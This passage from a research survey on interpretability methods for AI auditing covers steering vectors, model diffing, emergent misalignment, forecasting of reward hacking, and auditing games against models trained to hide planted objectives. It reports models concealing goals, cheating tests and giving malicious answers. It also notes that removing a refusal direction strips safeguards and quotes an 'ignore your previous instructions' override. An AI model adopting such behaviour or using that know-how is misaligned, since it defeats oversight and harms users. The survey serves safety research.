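Low scores alone could mean that the activations contained little of this information, but that would not easily explain the results of a reversed experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the describer and not to the target. A describer that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but the trained describer got 12 to 45 per cent right, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers may have been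 lucky guesses.

In a later version of the shuffled test, run by Karvonen and colleagues, oracles answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly on open models and 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained open models. The oracles had not learned the facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the target's activations. But the open target models answered more than 80 per cent correctly when the researchers asked them directly. Oracles are therefore a poor substitute for asking the model, unless it might conceal the answer.

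This criticism applies differently to NLAs, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and so shares its knowledge. If the verbaliser mentions a fact that the target learned in training, an auditor learns something true about the target, but the fact may not have been present in the activation, and the target may not have been using it at that moment.

### From a description to a tested claim

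NLAs are well suited to the start of an investigation, when nobody knows what to ask. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents without access to a model's training data found a hidden motive planted in the model 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. Like SAE features, NLAs can provide useful leads at this stage even if those leads are often wrong.

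Investigators need other evidence to establish that an explanation is right. If an NLA's description suggests that a model is trying to mislead a grader, they can check whether the theme recurs across tokens and whether it disappears when they remove the grader from the prompt. They can also edit the description and test whether steering with the edited version changes the behaviour as predicted. An attribution graph or a search of the training data provides a check that doesn't depend on the verbaliser. Another description from the same NLA is much weaker evidence, because the same training may have produced the same mistake.

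An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, so investigators must choose which tokens to examine and may miss the ones that matter.

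## Steering and editing

A probe or a written description can suggest what a model represents, but researchers have to change the representation to find out whether it affects behaviour. They can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, or edit it by changing its weights, which makes the effect permanent. Developers could also use either method as a safeguard, for example to make a model flatter its users less without retraining it.

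### Making a steering vector

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, built a vector for flattery with a procedure from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025). They took 20 questions and put an instruction before each. Five of the instructions told the model to flatter the user, and five told it to do the opposite. The model answered every combination ten times, which gave 1,000 flattering and 1,000 candid answers. Judge models then removed answers that were incoherent or didn't show the intended behaviour. The steering vector at a given layer is

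v = mean activation on flattering answers − mean activation on candid answers.

To steer the model, researchers replace the activation h at that layer with

h + a·v,

where a sets the strength. If activations had two dimensions and the two means were (3, 2) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 1). With a = 0.5, an activation of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3.5), which should make the answer more flattering. With a = −0.5 it becomes (1, 2.5), which should make it less so. The simplest methods add the same amount at every token.

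With a = −10, the activation would be (−18, −7), far from anything the later layers processed during training, and the model may ignore the question or write nonsense. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's instruction with every method whose strength was varied. When steering was applied in later layers, the intended concept generally kept getting stronger, but in earlier layers it eventually weakened too. The range of usable strengths may also shrink as models grow, although the evidence is a small, informal test in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*.

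### Inputs on which steering backfires

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on two chat models with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. The paper measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed as the steering strength increased. For several behaviours, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half the questions.

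Some of this variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. The vectors usually still worked when the system or user prompt changed, but less well on average. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for a safeguard, which has to work when a prompt has pushed the model towards bad behaviour.

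*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why steering can be unreliable. A steering vector is the average of the differences between many pairs of examples, and it may not resemble any one of those differences. If one pair differs by (3, 0) and another by (−1, 2), the average is (1, 1). Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both conditions before using a vector.

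Braun also used seven types of prompt to make steering vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can also tell the model in its prompt not to flatter people. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expresses the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it 0. The benchmark also tests most of the methods as detectors of the same concepts.

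| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
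| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, far ahead of the usual steering vectors. The table also shows that a direction's accuracy as a detector is a poor predictor of how well it steers. The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE features by detection accuracy greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

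In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels explain much of the SAEs' low score. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels than it had before, and it stayed ahead of the SAE features.

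Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. A prompt that asks for flattery changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token equally. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate the prompt:

h becomes h + a·ReLU(w·h + b)·z.

Here z is the learned direction, and the ReLU term uses the activation itself to set how strongly to steer at that token. The best version does this at every layer. The researchers tested it on three models and three traits (flattery, evil and hallucination), comparing methods at the strength where answers were as coherent as prompted ones. Ordinary steering vectors scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for expressing the trait, prompts scored 72 to 96, and the new method scored 84 to 96. The new method beat prompting on all three models, sometimes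 only slightly, and also beat it on AxBench. It did not consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions, but combining steering with a prompt worked better than the prompt alone.

A broader test later in 2026 was less favourable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and averaged eleven side effects, including changes in mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. On the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. When users wrote in other languages, most methods still expressed the concept, but the answers usually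 became even less relevant.

Steering may have an advantage over prompting when the user is trying to defeat the safeguard, since a user can write "ignore your previous instructions" but can't switch off a vector the developer adds to the activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, found that trained steering could suppress a concept even under prompt attacks that defeated a prompt meant to suppress it. This is a good reason to keep studying steering as a safeguard, even though prompts do better on ordinary requests.

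### Persona vectors during training

Chen and colleagues proposed using vectors for traits such as flattery, which they call persona vectors, to monitor training as well as to steer models. If a model's activations on neutral questions move along the flattery vector during fine-tuning, the model may be becoming more flattering. Before fine-tuning, developers can also run the training data through the original model and measure the activations along the vector.

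*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied both methods to models fine-tuned on false answers. Of eight persona vectors, those for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism showed the largest shifts, and the shifts were larger when the training answers were more wrong. The same three traits were already visible in the data before training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that examples that moved activations further along an "evil" vector led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. These results support persona vectors as a low-effort warning about known traits. They could miss changes in traits that have no vector, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to extract some traits.

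Developers can also use a persona vector to limit what a model learns. In preventative steering, they add the flattery vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model flattering, the weights need to change less in that direction during training. Chen and Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

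Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether preventative steering also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged flattery or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. The strongest preventative steering they tried reduced flattery to between 28 and 76 per cent, but hallucination only to between 70 and 95 per cent. MMLU scores barely changed.

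Refusals changed much more. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61 to 22 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 91 to 6 per cent on Qwen 2.5 14B. The fine-tuning data had apparently weakened refusals, and the steering may have prevented some of that damage. With the flattery vector, the same measure rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on Llama, while compliance on another benchmark fell. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. The large ones show that safety behaviour can change even when the MMLU score is stable.

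Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents it as easier to apply than preventative steering. Developers add to the training examples a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. But the behaviour can come back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still showed misaligned behaviour when the system prompt told them to be direct and honest.

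### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model's weights, such as the city it gives for the Eiffel Tower, without affecting anything else. The best-known method, ROME (Meng et al., 2022), begins with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt as the clean one. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. They then measure how much restoring each clean activation raises the probability of "Paris".

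Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these MLPs store facts, and designed a way to edit facts by changing the MLPs' weights.

ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. The neuron activations k at the last subject token act as a key, and the output Wk is the value the model retrieves. The researchers search for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", then change W so that this key retrieves it. In a simplified form, the change is

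W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The added matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector v* − Wk. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. If k is (1, 2), a key at right angles to it, such as (2, −1), retrieves the same value as before. But a similar key, such as (1, 1), receives 3/5 of the change, so the edit might also change a fact about another Paris landmark. ROME reduces this interference by adjusting the formula to account for the keys that occur in ordinary text.

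### Tracing does not show where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this and found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. The choice of layer mattered a good deal, but the tracing results for a fact did not help predict which layer would work best. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying facts. Tracing effects were related to success for one kind, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

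The result is less strange because the two experiments measure different things. Tracing shows that restoring an activation is enough to recover the answer under a certain kind of noise. An edit only has to put information about Rome into the residual stream early enough for later layers to use it, and a layer that played little part in recalling "Paris" may be able to do that. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited layer.

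The finding limits the conclusions from causal tracing to the intervention that researchers performed, but it doesn't invalidate the method. Researchers who want to know where to edit a model have to compare edits at different locations.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes information instead of replacing it. The simplest version removes one direction from the activations:

h becomes h − (h·u)u,

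where u is a direction of length 1. If u is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A linear probe can no longer read anything along u, but the model may represent the concept along other directions or in a nonlinear form. Other methods change the weights to make a model forget a subject, such as how to make a pathogen. Researchers then check how well the model answers questions on that subject, on closely related subjects and on unrelated ones. A method that removes dangerous biology along with most of ordinary biology has a high cost.

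A low score after erasure may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the erased facts and tested them on others. This recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy for knowledge from pretraining, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is a serious weakness for models whose weights are public, since anyone can do the extra training. Filtering the subject out of the data before training is an alternative, but it requires training a model from the beginning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues used filtering to remove proxies for biohazardous knowledge from models with 6.9 billion parameters.

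### Steering as a test and as a safeguard

There is better evidence for steering as a test of whether a representation affects a model's behavior than as a safeguard. In the clearest example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied refusal by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to chat models' activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction made them answer harmful ones.

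The test is more convincing if a random vector of the same length has no such effect and the model's other abilities stay intact. But like activation patching, it doesn't show how the model decides to refuse.

A test may need only one clear effect on a suitable set of prompts, but a safeguard has to work on nearly every input, including attackers' inputs, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Ordinary steering vectors don't meet that standard. Trained methods come closer and may be worth using alongside a prompt that users are likely to try to override. Auditors can accept more side effects, for instance when they steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, because nobody relies on the steered model's answers. The refusal experiment also shows a risk of the method, since anyone with access to a model's weights can use it to remove refusals.

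## Comparing models and tracing behaviour to training

Training changes models in ways nobody chose, and problems such as flattery and cheating on tests often arise during fine-tuning. Developers usually still have the model from before fine-tuning, so they can compare its internals with those of the fine-tuned model, a method called model diffing. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and probably changes the model much less, so the change may be easier to explain than the whole model.

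### Features found in only one model

Researchers can run both models on the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. To describe the differences as features, they can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both models at once. It turns the two models' activations for a token into a single sparse code, but gives every feature a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

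ĥ(base) = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

ĥ(chat) = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each f is a feature's strength, b is its direction in the base model (before chat training), and c is its direction in the chat model. If b's length is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features exist in the base model too. The original crosscoder loss penalises each feature by its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, one in each model. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 0.4, the base model's part of the loss is (0.15 − x)² + 0.4x, where x is the learned length. This is lowest at x = 0, while the learned length in the chat model is 0.8, so the feature looks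 exclusive to the chat model.

Under the same loss, the crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two exclusive ones with no added penalty. One feature with length 1 in both models adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the loss, and two exclusive features, each with length 1 in its own model, together add 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in the same direction.

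They fixed this with a batch top-k crosscoder, which limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise length, so a shared feature takes up one place instead of two. To check this, they measured how well each "chat-only" feature, suitably rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original crosscoder failed this test, while most of those from the batch top-k crosscoder passed.

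They also added features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. At the start of an answer, the half of the batch top-k features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. The features included one for false statements by the user and several for different grounds for refusal. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it reconstructed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

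A later version, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), reserves part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share. It found the relevant feature in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models in its test, compared with six for an earlier method. Another, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), extends the comparison to models with different architectures and presents its findings as leads that need checking by other means. Barez and colleagues report that Kempf and colleagues used a black-box alternative, in which a language model read pairs of answers from two models and summarised how they differed. It matched an SAE-based method on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

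### Personas and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

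To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features with large increases. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

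The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Many of the others concern sarcasm. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character makes the model more likely to give the incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data, but also more likely to show the character's other behaviour.

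In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model, which is better evidence that the persona existed before that training.

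*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training. In its experiments, the misaligned model's activations in deeper layers moved back towards those of the base model. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw similar levels of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. The two processes could still occur together.

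The most interesting result for safety is that, in models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code, so the feature was a more sensitive measure than the test prompts. But it did not predict what any one model would do later, because each mixture was a separate training run and the researchers had chosen the feature by studying models that were already misaligned.

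Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively easy because they knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that triggered it. They also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but the researchers don't know whether an auditor could have identified them as the important ones. They also expected short, narrow training to make the persona one of the largest changes in the model.

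### Readable traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed how conspicuous such changes can be in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to believe false facts, give bad advice, love cats or hide a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

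These averages still revealed the subject of the training data. When the team converted them into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject. Adding the average difference back to the model as a steering vector made it write text like its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

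An AI agent that received this information and could put five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the information did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected, and better on ordinary text in two of three models. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data also weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. However, mixing in ordinary text made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

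Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A method that finds a planted problem in a narrowly trained model may therefore do much worse on a problem that arose during normal development. Mixing in other data makes the test harder, but narrow training may leave other, unnoticed artefacts.

### Attribution to training data

Model diffing can show what changed, but not which examples changed it. Influence functions estimate what would happen to a behaviour if one training example had counted slightly more:

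influence = −∇M(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L(z) is the loss on training example z, and M(t) is the quantity to explain, such as the loss on a test answer t. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to each of the model's weights, and H is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would shift if z counted more in training, and multiplying it by the slope of M gives the effect of that shift on M(t).

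For example, a model with a single weight, w, has to predict the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(w − y)² on each. Training sets w to their average, 3, and H is 1. For a test value of 4, the slope of M, the test loss, is −1. The slope of the loss on the example 6 is −3, so the influence is −(−1)(−3) = −3. Increasing that example's weight in the training loss by 0.01 should lower the test loss by 0.03, and retraining lowers it by 0.029. Removing the example is a much larger change, equivalent to changing its weight by −⅓. By the formula, this should raise the test loss by 1, but it rises by about 2.6.

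The formula is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and because H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with eight billion weights. Researchers replace H with an approximation that can always be inverted, treat each layer separately, and split each layer's part into two small matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million. Another method, TracIn, avoids H by adding up the product of the two slopes at each of several saved stages of training.

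The most direct test is to retrain the model without certain examples and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers have done this by training many models on random subsets of the data, which takes far too much computation for a large language model. Bae and colleagues instead checked the estimates against a modified objective that keeps the model's weights and predictions close to the originals. The estimates agreed well with the results from that objective, but this doesn't show that they match full retraining. Even without retraining, researchers need a gradient for every training example they consider, and Barez and colleagues list memory and computation as remaining obstacles at the largest scale.

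Influence functions can find training examples that share no text with a model's output. For a request to translate a story about a dog into Chinese, one influential passage alternated English sentences about a singer's career with rough Chinese translations. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens for exact matches with a model's output, so it is well suited to finding memorised text but could not find a passage like this.

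These methods link training data to behaviour without examining the computation in between, so they aren't mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' definition. The survey includes them because they complement work on internals. Researchers can analyse a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to test it, as Anthropic's researchers did when a Claude model replied in the wrong language.

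### How mechanisms form

Researchers can see when a mechanism appears by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Induction heads are the standard example. These attention heads let a model that has read "A B C A B" predict "C" by looking back at the first "A B". In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models became much better at using earlier context. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the same improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone that induction heads cause the improvement.

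A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when its internal mechanism develops gradually. Small networks trained on modular addition may fit their training examples early but fail on new ones for a long time, then abruptly succeed. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been forming throughout the period when the networks seemed to make no progress on new examples. However, they could measure this development only because they had already worked out the finished mechanism.

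The local learning coefficient can be estimated without such knowledge. It measures how quickly the set of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss gets smaller. With one weight and a loss of w², cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower. With a loss of w⁴, it becomes only about 3 times narrower, so the coefficient is lower (¼ instead of ½). A lower value indicates a simpler solution, meaning one whose weights can be less precise. In small transformers, changes in the estimated coefficient have coincided with known stages of development, but Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

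### Forecasting failures

The most detailed test of early warning concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with tests that it could cheat in three known ways. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests and how it exploited them. Their score was the share of solutions for which judge models rated all three answers highly.

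The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time, those with high scores were cheating 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 per cent for those with low scores. The score therefore helped predict later cheating beyond what current behaviour showed. When the researchers switched to complete tests, cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but the score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps.

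But the score came from asking the model questions, which requires no access to its internals. Related directions in the activations appeared a few steps earlier still, but the researchers had built those directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after the cheating was established, so nobody could have used them as a warning during that run. The experiment also covered only one kind of task with known loopholes. Barez and colleagues cite another forecast of reward hacking, with an AUROC of 0.82, that used general training statistics such as the diversity of the model's outputs.

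Reading the training data is another strong baseline. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) predicted whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would make a failure such as flattery significantly more common. A language model inspected the data and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined those ratings with how often the failure usually emerged and how prone the original model was to it. The method reached an AUROC of 0.801 on datasets and stronger models it had not been fitted to, while leading language models asked for a direct prediction scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The paper measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect open-ended behaviour. It did not test forecasts based on activations, such as those from persona vectors, so it is unknown whether these would do better.

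Researchers can often explain an unwanted change in a model's behaviour once they know about it, and the work on personas has produced an explanation that has held up in tests on several models. There is little evidence yet that researchers can predict such changes better by looking inside a model than by questioning it or reading its training data. For a convincing test, they would choose the internal signal and its alarm threshold using one set of training runs, then compare its warnings with those of the two simpler methods on new runs whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

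## Audits of models with planted problems

An auditor must find what, if anything, is wrong with a model, often without knowing where to look. Audits of ordinary models are hard to score because nobody has a full list of the models' flaws. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model and check whether auditors can find it.

### How an auditing game works

One team trains the flaw into the model. Another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model with a fixed set of tools and a time limit, and a judge compares its report with the truth. Researchers can measure what a tool contributes by running the game with and without it:

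uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

How much an interpretability tool helps in an audit depends on what else the auditors can use. An SAE might help auditors who can otherwise only chat with the model, but add nothing for auditors who can also search its training data.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics. AI agents can start the same investigation many times with no memory of earlier attempts. But agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help a person.

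### The model that pleases reward models

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with human teams for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training on human feedback. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

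The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. The model first learned from made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could do harm, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The other five served as a test, because a model that also acts on them has probably learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

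Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. These three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to expose the aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider access to the training data crucial to their success.

The game provides little evidence about how well interpretability works on its own, because the team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data. Even the SAE depended on that data, since its own training text included the made-up documents.

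*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that unusual prompts also produced some evidence in the original game. Samples revealed information about reward-model biases 1.2 per cent of the time when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own answer, and 11.4 per cent of the time when it continued a third-person text about the assistant.

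### Auditing agents

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this challenge to develop the agent.

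Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But agents succeeded with an SAE only when its training text included the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

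### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could reveal the hidden aim without the training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text with none of the made-up documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

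Without the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with only the other tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's output described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. It didn't reliably help agents, whether or not they had the training data.

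NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than those with all the data, and an NLA gave them no benefit. They often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost at once. Agents with all the data looked mainly in the later training data, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start there.

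NLAs mostly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already noticed to its cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The choice of layer helped the NLA somewhat. The researchers took activations from a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

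The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so some of its descriptions may come from its own memory of the made-up documents instead of the activation.

### AuditBench

Ranking tools requires testing them on more than one hidden aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built *AuditBench* around 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

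The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is more generous than a real audit would be. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
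| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool had an uplift of 22.5 percentage points, while steering towards honesty had an uplift of −13.2 points. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

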